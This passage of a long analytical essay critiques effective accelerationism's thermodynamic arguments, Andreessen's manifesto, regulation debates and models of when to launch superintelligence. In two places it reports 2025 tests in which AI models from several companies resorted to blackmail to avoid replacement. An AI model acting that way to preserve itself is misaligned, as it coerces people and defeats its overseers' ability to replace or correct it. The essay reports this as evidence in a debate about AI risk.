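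5. People should help this process along and leave it free to adapt, without much regulation.

The first premise is ordinary physics. For the second, Jezos and Bayeslord cited Jeremy England, then a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had asked how much heat a thing must give off to copy itself.

### England's result

The laws that govern colliding molecules work equally well in reverse, so any process that can happen can in principle also run backwards. But if a process gives off heat, running it backwards requires that heat to return from the surroundings, which is very unlikely. The more heat a process releases, the less likely it is to run backwards.

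England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this to a replicator, meaning anything that makes copies of itself, such as a bacterium. The forward process turns one replicator into two, and the reverse turns the new copy back into the raw materials it came from. His result is:

Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g/d)

Here Q is the heat released in making one copy, T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. ΔS is the change in internal entropy, meaning the entropy of the replicator and the materials around it, in units of k. The growth rate g is how often each replicator copies itself, d is how often a copy reverts to raw materials, and ln is the natural logarithm. The left side is the total entropy that making one copy produces. If copying happens 1,000 times as often as reversion, that total must be at least ln(1,000), or about 6.9.

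In the preprint of the paper, England (2012) applied this to an RNA molecule that can copy itself in about an hour and lasts about four years. The ratio of the two times is about 35,000, so each copy must produce at least 10.5 units of entropy. He estimated the minimum heat at about 7 kilocalories per mole, and the real reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts millions of years, so the same reaction at the same speed would have to release about 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than it can supply. The minimum heat for copying at a given speed is therefore higher for a durable thing than for a fragile one. England thought this might help explain why RNA came before DNA in the history of life.

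He estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off at most about six times the minimum heat, MIT News reported. He was impressed by how little heat it wasted.

Physicists have since questioned how useful the formula is for understanding real organisms. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, called England's proposal "stimulating and elegant" but pointed out that bacteria die and leave waste rather than turning back into sugar and oxygen. Dying is a separate process from copying and has no fixed relation to it. If d is the rate at which *E. coli* actually die, the formula requires at least 7.6 units of entropy per division. England estimated that a division produces 330 billion units, so the limit is true but of almost no use to biologists.

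Kolchinsky also showed that a population cannot have constant per-head rates of both growth and reversion without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. A molecule that speeds up copying also speeds up the reverse reaction, so each copy reverts faster as the population grows. The formula therefore cannot describe the steady exponential growth that biologists usually use g and d to describe.

### From a minimum to a cosmic preference

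England's formula sets a minimum on the heat an organism must give off to reproduce. Even if it held for every organism, it would not support the claim that the universe favours whatever dissipates more. The formula allows two bacteria to divide equally fast while one gives off twice as much heat as the other. When food is short, the one that gives off less heat will probably leave more descendants.

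The best case for e/acc comes from turning the formula round, so that it sets a ceiling on growth:

g ≤ d × e^(Q/kT + ΔS)

A replicator that dissipates more heat has a higher maximum growth rate, but it won't necessarily grow faster. Whether it uses the extra energy to reproduce or wastes it depends on its biology and surroundings, which the formula leaves out.

Jezos and Bayeslord relied more directly on "dissipative adaptation", a hypothesis from England's later work on matter continually driven by an outside source of energy. Such matter can end up in arrangements that it reached by absorbing and dissipating an unusual amount of energy. This is closer to what e/acc's argument requires, but the effect depends on how the energy arrives and which arrangements are within reach, and matter that absorbed a lot of energy to reach its present form need not go on doing so. The founders also derived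 their claim from a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines three separate results, none of which ranks possible futures of civilisation by how much energy they use.

Verdon now connects progress to a "generalized second law of thermodynamics", and told Manifold that this law makes progress inevitable. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), some think that no generalised law is necessary, because the traditional one already covers open systems if physicists count the entropy that flows in and out. In either form, the second law requires total entropy not to fall. It doesn't require entropy to rise as fast as possible, and both lifeless and inhabited planets are consistent with it.

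He also draws on Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who argues that living things act to reduce surprise, and said that he was preparing papers with people from Friston's circle. In Friston's theory, "free energy" measures how badly an organism's model of the world fits what it senses, and organisms try to minimise it. E/acc's supporters want civilisation to capture free energy in the physical sense. The two can be related, since an accurate model may help an animal to find food, but a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

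### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the universe did favour greater use of energy, people would still need a reason to help. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that statements about what is true do not by themselves show what anyone ought to do. A reader of the *Notes* made the same objection with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, explaining that it is the "will of the universe" for her to die so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things.

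Verdon replies that physics is the only firm ground for ethics, because people can hide bad assumptions in ordinary language. He said in an interview with Manifold that suffering is not "an objective thing" in physics. He sees pleasure and pain as rough signals of an organism's chances of survival, so he thinks it makes more sense to aim at persistence itself. He thinks people who aim at pleasure end up with slot machines and drugs. He compares critics who want a more human-centred ethics to those who attacked Galileo for saying that the Earth was not the centre of the universe.

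Verdon is right that pleasure alone makes a poor goal, but his choice of persistence is a value judgement, just as the choice of happiness is. Physics doesn't define "good" any more than it defines "suffering", and a physicist can measure how long something lasts without learning whether it should. Persistence as a goal also doesn't account for why a person with a painful but not life-threatening condition has a good reason to want relief, even though relief would not help her survive or reproduce.

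He also argues from selection. His slogan is "Accelerate or die," by which he means that people who reject technology will have less influence on the future because their genes and ideas will spread less. That is a reason to accelerate only for people who want such influence, not for somebody who cares more about how people live than about whose ideas last longest. The prediction is also uncertain, since religious groups that restrict technology, such as the Amish, have large families and are growing quickly.

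Changing the goal from dissipation to persistence alters the argument more than Verdon acknowledges. A forest fire releases in days the energy that trees stored over decades, so someone who only wanted more dissipation would have to prefer the fire to the forest. Verdon avoids this by counting only the energy a system uses to maintain itself and grow. But if the goal is for civilisation to last, speed is good only when it makes survival more likely. Verdon and his opponents disagree about whether fast AI development does that, and thermodynamics cannot settle the question.

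Verdon's other defence is that resistance is useless, since nobody has "the power to stop progress". Yet he spent much of the same interview warning that his opponents might stop it by creating a world government. The two statements are consistent only if he means that people can delay progress and would do great harm by delaying it. Land and other determinists also had to concede this.

### The Kardashev scale

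E/acc measures progress on the Kardashev scale. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classing civilisations by the power they use, with separate types for a planet, a star and a galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which has a logarithm of 13.3. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives about 0.73. A civilisation reaches Type I at 10¹⁶ watts, Type II at 10²⁶ and Type III at 10³⁶. On his show Manifold, the physicist Stephen Hsu imagined aliens admiring a humanity that had captured half the Sun's output, which would put humanity at about 2.03.

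Each rise of 0.1 on the scale takes ten times as much power. Humanity would need 500 times its present power to reach Type I, which would take a little over 300 years if energy use grew by 2 per cent a year. Heat is another obstacle, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If 10¹⁶ watts came from nuclear fusion on Earth, the heat would be about 20 watts for every square metre of the planet, roughly five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Using sunlight would add much less heat, because that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but at that scale much of the industry would probably have to move into space. Verdon favours this, and he praised Elon Musk's plans for a swarm of satellites that collect sunlight.

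The Kardashev scale measures how much power a civilisation uses, regardless of what people do with it. A household that replaces old light bulbs with LEDs gets the same light for a fraction of the electricity, and so lowers K slightly. Verdon's own company aims to get more computing from each watt, which does not in itself raise K. He answers by multiplying watts by intelligence per watt to get the total intelligence of civilisation, which he calls "the ultimate good". Increasing that total is a different aim from capturing energy, and it is harder to measure because nobody has a unit of intelligence that covers a chess program, a brain and a company.

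He advises young people to find whatever they can do that would move civilisation up the scale fastest. For most people, this means working on rockets, energy, biology or AI. A person could accept the advice because they want cheap power or better medicine, without believing any of the physics.

### Machines after people

Jezos and Bayeslord wrote in 2022 that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. They contrasted e/acc with transhumanism, which they thought was too attached to the human form. Jezos called himself a post-humanist. He thought consciousness would have to move into machines to reach the stars, and that working directly on that move was one of the best ways to help civilisation grow.

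They argued from evolution that humans would not exist if every species had been able to prevent a better-adapted one from branching off. That is true, and people can be glad of it, but it gives them no reason to accept their own replacement. Earlier apes would have had good reason to object if they had understood what was coming.

Many people would regard a universe full of clever machines that feel nothing as a disaster. The *Notes* say not to worry about such "zombie" intelligences, because evolution would put them at a disadvantage against conscious ones. This is one of the text's least supported claims. Nobody knows whether consciousness makes a system more capable, and software already beats people at chess and at predicting the shapes of proteins without any sign that it feels anything. If unconscious machines turned out to be cheaper and just as capable, competition would favour them,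 and the process that e/acc wants to speed up would remove the consciousness that Jezos hoped to spread.

Verdon put the matter more gently on Manifold. He expected some people to change their own genes with AI's help, some to merge with machines and some to live alongside fully artificial minds, while people who stayed as they are would slowly die out. He wanted a "symbiotic" relationship between humans and machines, not a parasitic one, and said that people should consider how to align human culture with the survival of machines as well as the reverse. Hsu told him that some people would not accept the end of humanity in exchange for any gain. Verdon replied that evolution had given them this preference. That explains the preference's origin, but few people think less of parents' love for their children because it also evolved.

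Verdon expects AI to be peaceful because current systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence". He thinks that people who threaten to unplug machines or bomb data centres may create the conflict they fear. Tests that Anthropic published in 2025 provide some evidence against his claim about self-persistence. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail when they were given information that somebody planned to replace them. The tests were artificial, but they show that a model can act to preserve itself even though nobody set out to give it that aim.

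Many supporters never took up this side of e/acc. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, by a veteran of the Extropians' mailing lists, described the movement as a welcome return to the Extropians' old subjects, including biotechnology and space settlement. Other supporters simply liked new technology and expected it to make life longer and better.

### Variety, open models and concentrated power

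E/acc's case against regulation rests partly on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which says roughly that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. A similar pattern appears among companies. If every firm grows by 3 per cent a year, the average growth rate stays at 3 per cent. If half of them grow by 1 per cent and half by 5, the average also starts at 3 per cent but rises to about 3.4 after ten years, because the faster firms have become a larger part of the economy. Jezos and Bayeslord argued that regulation reduces this variety and so slows improvement. Like Hayek, they also argued that planners cannot gather enough information to steer a complex society.

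Hsu objected that people worried about AI would accept as much variety as possible if they could cut off the small chance of catastrophe. Verdon answered that nobody can "make that trade", because the rare events that bring disaster and the rare inventions that bring great gains come from the same freedom to experiment. That is sometimes true, but drug companies test thousands of compounds under rules that stop dangerous ones from reaching the public, and those rules block some good medicines without ending invention. Start-up investors can afford to lose their money on nine companies because the tenth may repay them, but no later success could make up for an experiment that killed everyone.

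Verdon most fears a large gap in AI power. He thinks a company or government far ahead of everyone else could predict other people's behaviour and control them. He also thinks central power attracts people who want to abuse it, and that whoever captures it gets everything. He therefore supports open models, which anyone can download and run, and wants Americans to have a right to own computing power, like their constitutional right to own guns. He and Hsu agreed that a real halt to AI would require a world government able to inspect "every person in a basement", a prospect that also alarmed Thiel.

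This is e/acc's strongest argument, and people who reject the movement's physics can still accept it. Many researchers who fear AI also fear that a few companies or governments will control it. Open models carry a risk, though, because nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. Verdon expects defenders with good AI to keep up with attackers. That is plausible for software, which a company can repair in days. It is less plausible for a new virus, because even a vaccine that scientists design overnight takes months to test, make and distribute.

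It is also unclear whether free markets would spread power over AI. Training the best models takes data centres that only a few companies can afford. Verdon himself says that clever systems gain resources and then use them to gain more, which would tend to strengthen the leader. Governments have usually used antitrust law, a form of regulation, to deal with such concentrations of power.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object most to e/acc's "blind faith in markets". They argue that companies competing for profit and speed will build AI that serves growth at the expense of people and the environment. They are post-growth economists, who think rich countries should stop pursuing growth, so readers who disagree will find parts of their case unconvincing. Their point about competition does not depend on that view, since a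 company that delays a product for safety tests can lose customers to one that doesn't. Mother Jones objects that societies already know how to reduce homelessness and child mortality but choose not to pay for it. More intelligence would not change that choice by itself, though it could make the remedies cheaper.

Verdon told Manifold that he used to want no central control but now thinks some balance is necessary. He thinks little information reaches the top of a large society, so the people there should make only a few broad decisions, as the Federal Reserve does when it sets an interest rate. He could imagine some AI regulation of this kind, but said it was best to have none "until we figure out" how the technology works.

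### What e/acc took from Land

The founders credited Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Verdon still calls himself "Landian" in that sense. They also borrowed Land's "technocapital singularity" and his word "hyperstition". But whereas Land promised people nothing, Verdon promises longer lives, cheap intelligence and a personal AI that each user owns. Unlike Land, e/acc also tells its followers what is good and how to work for it, and in this respect it resembles the effective altruism it set out to mock.

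Verdon's politics differ from Land's too. Land came to admire the company-state, in which residents have no vote. Verdon calls democracy "highly imperfect", but he objects to centralised AI partly because he thinks it would make democracy an illusion.

Writers who know the older accelerationism have mostly been unimpressed. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) calls e/acc "rubbish" and a rebranding of neoliberal market optimism for the age of AI. The charge of rebranding fits much of what e/acc's supporters post, which could have appeared in *Wired* in 1995. But it doesn't account for the founders' indifference to whether people remain human, which owes more to Land and the Extropians.

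The change of mood is clearest in the idea of hyperstition. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit's version was a strange theory about fictions that make themselves real, while Verdon's is close to the advice to think positively. He says that people who dwell on AI catastrophe make it more likely, and compares them to drivers who steer towards whatever they look at. The founding of DeepMind supports his claim, and he credits people who worry about AI with starting the current AI boom. But a warning can also prevent what it predicts, as the warning that computers would fail in 2000 probably did.

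### The movement in 2026

In the July 2026 interview, Verdon said of the fight against regulation, "We won, right? At least for now." He thought AI laboratories had been a "monoculture" of people worried about safety when he arrived in the Bay Area, and that e/acc had given the other side a voice. He called the Trump administration's AI policy good so far but said things might be shifting back. His main evidence for e/acc's influence was that prominent people had adopted the label and policy had then moved his way. Companies with far more money wanted the same policies, so the order of events doesn't show how much e/acc contributed.

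E/acc has no membership and calls itself leaderless, so nobody can say how many people belong to it or how many of them accept the argument from physics. Verdon sees a divide within the Bay Area, where start-up founders in San Francisco lean towards e/acc and Berkeley remains the centre of concern about AI risk. At a conference in Berkeley, he gave an interview for a documentary, and one of the filmmakers said that somebody had objected to giving him a platform. Verdon said he had come to debate his opponents. He also said that people who had been depressed about AI often wrote to thank him, and that some of them had gone on to start companies.

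In an informal Twitter poll cited by The New Atlantis, the movement's early followers split about evenly between left and right. The magazine also quoted Jezos calling the fight between the two the "previous culture war". In November 2026, he posted that the Democratic Party was allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States.

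## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the case against regulating AI, 2023 to 2026

Marc Andreessen wanted much the same policy as the founders of e/acc, but he based his case on economics instead of thermodynamics and reached a wider public. He helped write Mosaic, the first popular web browser, and co-founded Netscape. Since 2009 he and Ben Horowitz have run the firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in many AI companies. In June 2023 a16z published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World".

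Andreessen claims that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health to settling quarrels. He expects AI to give everyone more of it, so he calls developing AI "a moral obligation". He then discusses five fears. AI will not kill everyone, he argues, because it is only mathematics and code, with no goals of its own, and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He says attempts to stop it from ruining society with lies and hate speech will end in censorship. In his view, it will not cause mass unemployment, because cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on new things, which other people must make. Nor does he think it will concentrate wealth, because its owners earn the most by selling it to everyone. He accepts only the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and he adds a sixth, that China might win the race to build it.

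The comparison with a toaster is the weakest part of Andreessen's argument, because the danger of a machine depends on what it does. A chess program is not alive, but it reliably beats people who try to stop it from winning. Andreessen also asked what testable hypothesis people worried about AI had. Researchers later provided a partial answer with tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. The toaster comparison also fits poorly with his argument in the same essay that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world".

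### The manifesto of October 2023

That October, Andreessen (2023) turned the essay's outlook into a creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" in it. Andreessen reasons that economies can grow only through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he argues, lasting growth has to come from technology. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value of what they invent, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". However, Nordhaus's figure is an average for the American economy, and it compares only the gains of sellers and buyers, leaving out harm to anyone else.

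He also relies on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Andreessen thinks this guarantees high employment however good machines become. The principle suggests that people would still have something to sell, but it doesn't determine their wages. If a machine can do a clerk's work for a dollar an hour, no employer will pay the clerk much more than that. Andreessen also expects prices to fall, which would help, though land prices might not fall.

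Andreessen takes the "techno-capital machine", the spiral of markets and technology, from Nick Land. Land had called mankind its temporary host, but Andreessen writes that the machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. In this he agrees with the Californian ideologues, who had always claimed that markets and technology serve people.

The best-known passage is a list of enemies. Andreessen says these are bad ideas, not bad people, and that they have demoralised society for sixty years under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". The list also includes monopolies, cartels and central planning. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) took his faith in technology seriously but said this list was where he "jumps the shark". Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023),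 by another technology optimist, objected that people who look for better ways to handle a technology's problems are not enemies of progress, and that treating them as enemies limits growth. Air travel supports that view, since passengers came to trust it partly because investigators worked out why each aeroplane crashed and regulators made airlines act on the findings.

Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints". It includes Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly, George Gilder and Louis Rossetto, all associated with *Wired*, as well as Friedrich Hayek, Ray Kurzweil, Nick Land, the two people who wrote the e/acc principles, and John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. The list is good evidence that Andreessen knew both the Californian Ideology and accelerationism and wanted to claim them, but it doesn't show which of these writers changed Andreessen's mind about anything.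 The Conversation's *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak, dangerous philosophy* treats the manifesto as the 2023 form of the Californian Ideology.

The manifesto's list of saints also includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism and later helped to write the Fascist manifesto of 1919. Andreessen paraphrases Marinetti's call for a "violent assault" on unknown forces, replacing poetry with technology. Critics emphasized the connection to Marinetti. But Andreessen also praises liberal democracies and lists Bertrand Russell, a socialist, among the saints, so the borrowing is better evidence of his taste for struggle than of his politics. His firm still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued a 2023 conversation about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

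### What regulators cannot know

Andreessen's first argument against regulation comes from Hayek. He writes that the useful information is "in the hands of the people closest to the buyer", while people at the centre know nothing. This problem is worse with a general-purpose technology. An official who had to approve uses of language models in 2021 could not have listed most of what people now do with them, let alone compared the value of those uses. Rules also go out of date. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so the threshold becomes a less accurate measure of danger over time.

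The people closest to the buyer know what the buyer wants, but they have no special knowledge of how a product affects third parties, and its price doesn't reflect those effects. For example, a virus that a criminal designed with AI could infect people who were never customers of the AI company. Hayek accepted this point, writing in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours were compatible with competition. A few laboratories hold the most important knowledge about dangerous AI, whereas knowledge about tin is dispersed among millions of people. A law could require the laboratories to disclose what they know.

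Hayek may seem an odd hero for techno-optimists, because he fiercely attacked what he called the "religion of the engineers", the faith of the French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon and his followers that technical experts could reorganise society. Farrell notes the conflict but still calls Hayek that religion's "True Prophet". Andreessen can reply that Saint-Simon's engineers were going to give orders, while his have to find willing customers. He can also point out that a rule requiring disclosure is very different from a licensing office. This difference limits the argument, which counts heavily against officials who choose among products but much less against officials who collect information or make companies pay for damage.

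### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle noticed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had been supported both by Baptists, who wanted less drinking, and by bootleggers, who wanted the legal shops closed. The Baptists gave politicians a moral case to repeat in public, and the bootleggers made the money. Andreessen applies this idea to AI regulation, with American Prohibition as his example, and thinks the bootleggers usually win. SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023) reports that he defines the Baptists as people who sincerely believe society needs new rules and the bootleggers as people who stand to profit from them.

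If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a company with sales of $10 billion spends a thousandth of its revenue on it, while a start-up with sales of $10 million spends all of its revenue. The large company may therefore welcome the law even if it complains about it. Regulators also depend on the industry for expertise and often hope to work in it later. When Sam Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, many people who were not accelerationists suspected that OpenAI would like to have fewer rivals.

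Andreessen's historical case is weaker than his theory. He argues that big banks took over the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, and that they are now "much, much larger". The assets of JPMorgan Chase, the largest, grew by nearly 80 per cent, from about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2008 to $3.9 trillion at the end of 2023, but the American economy grew by almost 90 per cent in dollar terms over the same period. Very few new banks opened after 2010, which fits his account better, though low interest rates had also made small banks less profitable.

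Andreessen extends the word "bootlegger" to anyone who receives a salary or grant for warning about AI. By that test he is one himself, since his firm profits if the companies it invests in face fewer rules. An industry can also capture a government by getting it to do nothing. He concedes that the arguments need an answer on their merits, whatever the motives behind them.

Legislators can also write laws that spare small companies, for instance by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Opponents reply that lawmakers tend to lower such thresholds later, and that a start-up that builds on a large company's model suffers if the large company becomes more cautious. Both can happen, so the theory of capture is a good reason to check who could afford to comply with a bill, but it applies to some bills much more than others.

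### Permission and experiment

Regulators have good reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a harmful product they approve will be on the news, but they will never hear from the people a rejected product would have helped. When the American drug regulator, the FDA, approved timolol for heart attack survivors in 1981, it estimated that the drug might save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Critics pointed out that patients in Europe had been taking similar drugs for years.

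Andreessen's own example is nuclear power. He wrongly claims that its opponents invented the precautionary principle, which comes largely from West German laws on air pollution, to stop it. High building costs and interest rates also did much to end American nuclear construction. But he is right that people died because reactors weren't built. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and the countries that stopped building reactors burned more coal than they needed to.

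The case for letting people experiment freely with AI is that nobody can work out its good uses without trying them. Thousands of people try things, most attempts fail with little loss, and others copy the ones that work. Requiring permission first removes the unusual ideas, because applicants have to explain in advance why an idea will succeed.

Free experiment works when errors are small, visible and reversible. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, damaged about 10,000 babies worldwide before doctors understood the cause. The United States avoided almost all of this harm because Frances Kelsey, an FDA examiner, kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence. An AI that helped somebody start a pandemic would be a worse error, and humanity might never recover from one that escaped human control. Defenders of free experiment can answer that almost no AI product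 poses such risks, and that licensing requirements for the dangerous few tend to spread to all the others. The first point is correct, and it supports testing the most capable models while leaving products such as recipe apps alone.

### Waiting for the harm

In the June essay Andreessen argues that the law already covers crimes committed with AI, because hacking, theft, terrorism and making biological weapons are illegal whatever tool the criminal uses. "And if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use," he writes. He also wants a major effort to use AI for defence, such as cryptographic signatures that prove a video is real. Waiting lets legislators learn what they are regulating. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the draft contained so little about general-purpose models that lawmakers had to add provisions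 for them during the negotiations.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the difficulty of controlling a new technology. While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, so many people and companies depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. People came to depend on both cars and social media before the harm they did was plain.

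Punishment also does nothing to deter an attacker who expects to die, and if an AI causes harm that nobody intended, prosecutors may have no one to charge. Civil liability is a better substitute for rules, since a company that must pay for damage has a reason to prevent it and knows its own product best. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a firm worth $100 billion risks causing $10 trillion of damage, it stands to lose only a hundredth of that amount and will take too little care. Governments could require insurance, or agree now on rules that take effect only when a test shows that an AI has a particular dangerous ability. An accelerationist could accept such rules, since they would apply only after evidence of danger, but somebody would have to run the tests.

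### The cost of delay

The manifesto's most serious claim is that slowing AI kills people. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," Andreessen writes, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder". The underlying point is sound, because the deaths of people who would have lived if a cure had come sooner matter as much as deaths in an accident. But calling them murder is hard to defend. By the same reasoning, anyone who spends money on a holiday instead of malaria nets is a murderer, and so is an engineer who raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, which amounts on average to 82 million deaths.

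How much this matters depends on what the delay buys. A delay breaks even when it lowers the chance of extinction by

deaths the delay fails to prevent ÷ people who would die in an extinction

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 30 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, a year's delay for safety work would save lives on balance only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.37 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 9 would save 82 million lives on average, so the delay would be worthwhile. Cutting it from 1 per cent to 0.9 would save only 8.2 million, and the accelerationists would be right to oppose the delay.

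The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The last column below adds everyone who would be born over the next million years at today's rate of about 130 million births a year.

| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Break-even cut in risk, people now alive (percentage points) | Break-even cut, with future generations (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.73 | 0.00005 |
| 30 million | 0.37 | 0.00002 |
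| 6 million | 0.07 | 0.000005 |
| 600,000 | 0.007 | 0.0000005 |

The lower rows may be more realistic for the first years, because new medicines need trials, factories and clinics as well as ideas. Most proposed rules would also delay AI by much less than a year. If we assume 30 million deaths, a month-long safety test breaks even at 0.03 percentage points.

In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) asks who is actually trying to slow AI in science and medicine. A law on the most powerful general models need not affect a program that reads X-rays. This objection weakens as general models do more of the research, because slowing them then also slows the cures.

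Nobody knows how large the risk is or how much a year of delay would lower it. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of computer scientists put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. For someone who puts it at 10 per cent, a year of delay needs to remove only about a twenty-seventh of the danger to be worth 30 million lives. Andreessen thinks there is no danger to remove, so by the same arithmetic any delay is pure loss.

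### If future generations count

Nick Bostrom made the case about future people in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of settling space sooner. He estimated that if humanity could eventually settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay would forgo the chance of about 100 trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses about a billionth of that future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

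That conclusion is awkward for Andreessen, who hopes for 50 billion people on Earth and many more in space. If those future people matter to him, extinction would be much worse than the loss of everyone now alive. He could instead take the respectable philosophical position that people who are never born lose nothing, but then he couldn't use their future existence as a reason to hurry.

Even someone who counts future generations shouldn't wait forever to launch AGI, because humanity might die out from another cause first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background risk against the risk of launching. The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would add as much risk from other sources as it removes from AI. If the background risk is one in a thousand a year, the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay rises from a billionth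 to about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could become a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for selfish people to accept more risk.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much danger people should accept in return for wealth. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* describes how he began with back-of-the-envelope sums and was surprised by the result. In the simple model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how long to run it before switching it off for good. The planner should stop when one more year's growth is worth no more than one more year's risk:

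g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c)

Here g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, c consumption per person, u(c) the wellbeing it brings, and u′(c) the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. Suppose first that each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and that a year of life at today's income is worth six times a year's consumption. The best running time is then 1/δ − 6/g, or 100 − 60 = 40 years. There is about a one in three chance that people do not survive those 40 years. If they do, they end up about 55 times as rich.

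If each doubling of income adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, the planner switches AI off after about four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction for a 57 per cent rise in income. Economists regard both assumptions as plausible, but they lead to such different answers that a government can't use the model to decide what to do. The model does show that growth alone is a poor reason to risk extinction once people are fairly rich, because extra income then adds less to their wellbeing, while extinction would still take all of it away.

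When Jones also lets AI lower ordinary death rates through cures, the planner tolerates far more risk, because AI can now save lives as well as endanger them. His result therefore supports Andreessen's argument about medicine much better than the one about abundance. The model also leaves out safety research, so its planner gains nothing by pausing to learn. Tom Houlden added that possibility in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), and after correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

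Spending can sometimes make AI safer without delaying it. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's income to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. Anyone who thinks AI is at least that dangerous should be willing to spend on a similar scale.

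### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question, this time considering only people who are already alive. He rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette and compares it instead to an operation on a patient with heart disease, who will die without it and might die during it. About 170,000 people die every day, so the world without superintelligence is not safe either.

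His first model compares launching now with never launching. People have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching would then raise average life expectancy for any risk of extinction below 97 per cent, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 would be more than 40. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

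In the next model people can wait while researchers make AI safer. These are some of the best waiting times that Bostrom calculates:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

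Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate speed, because fast research is soon done and waiting for slow research achieves little. The results also depend heavily on how future years are valued. When Bostrom values each year 3 per cent less than the year before, as economists often do, the wait for an 80 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year rises from 14 years to 76.

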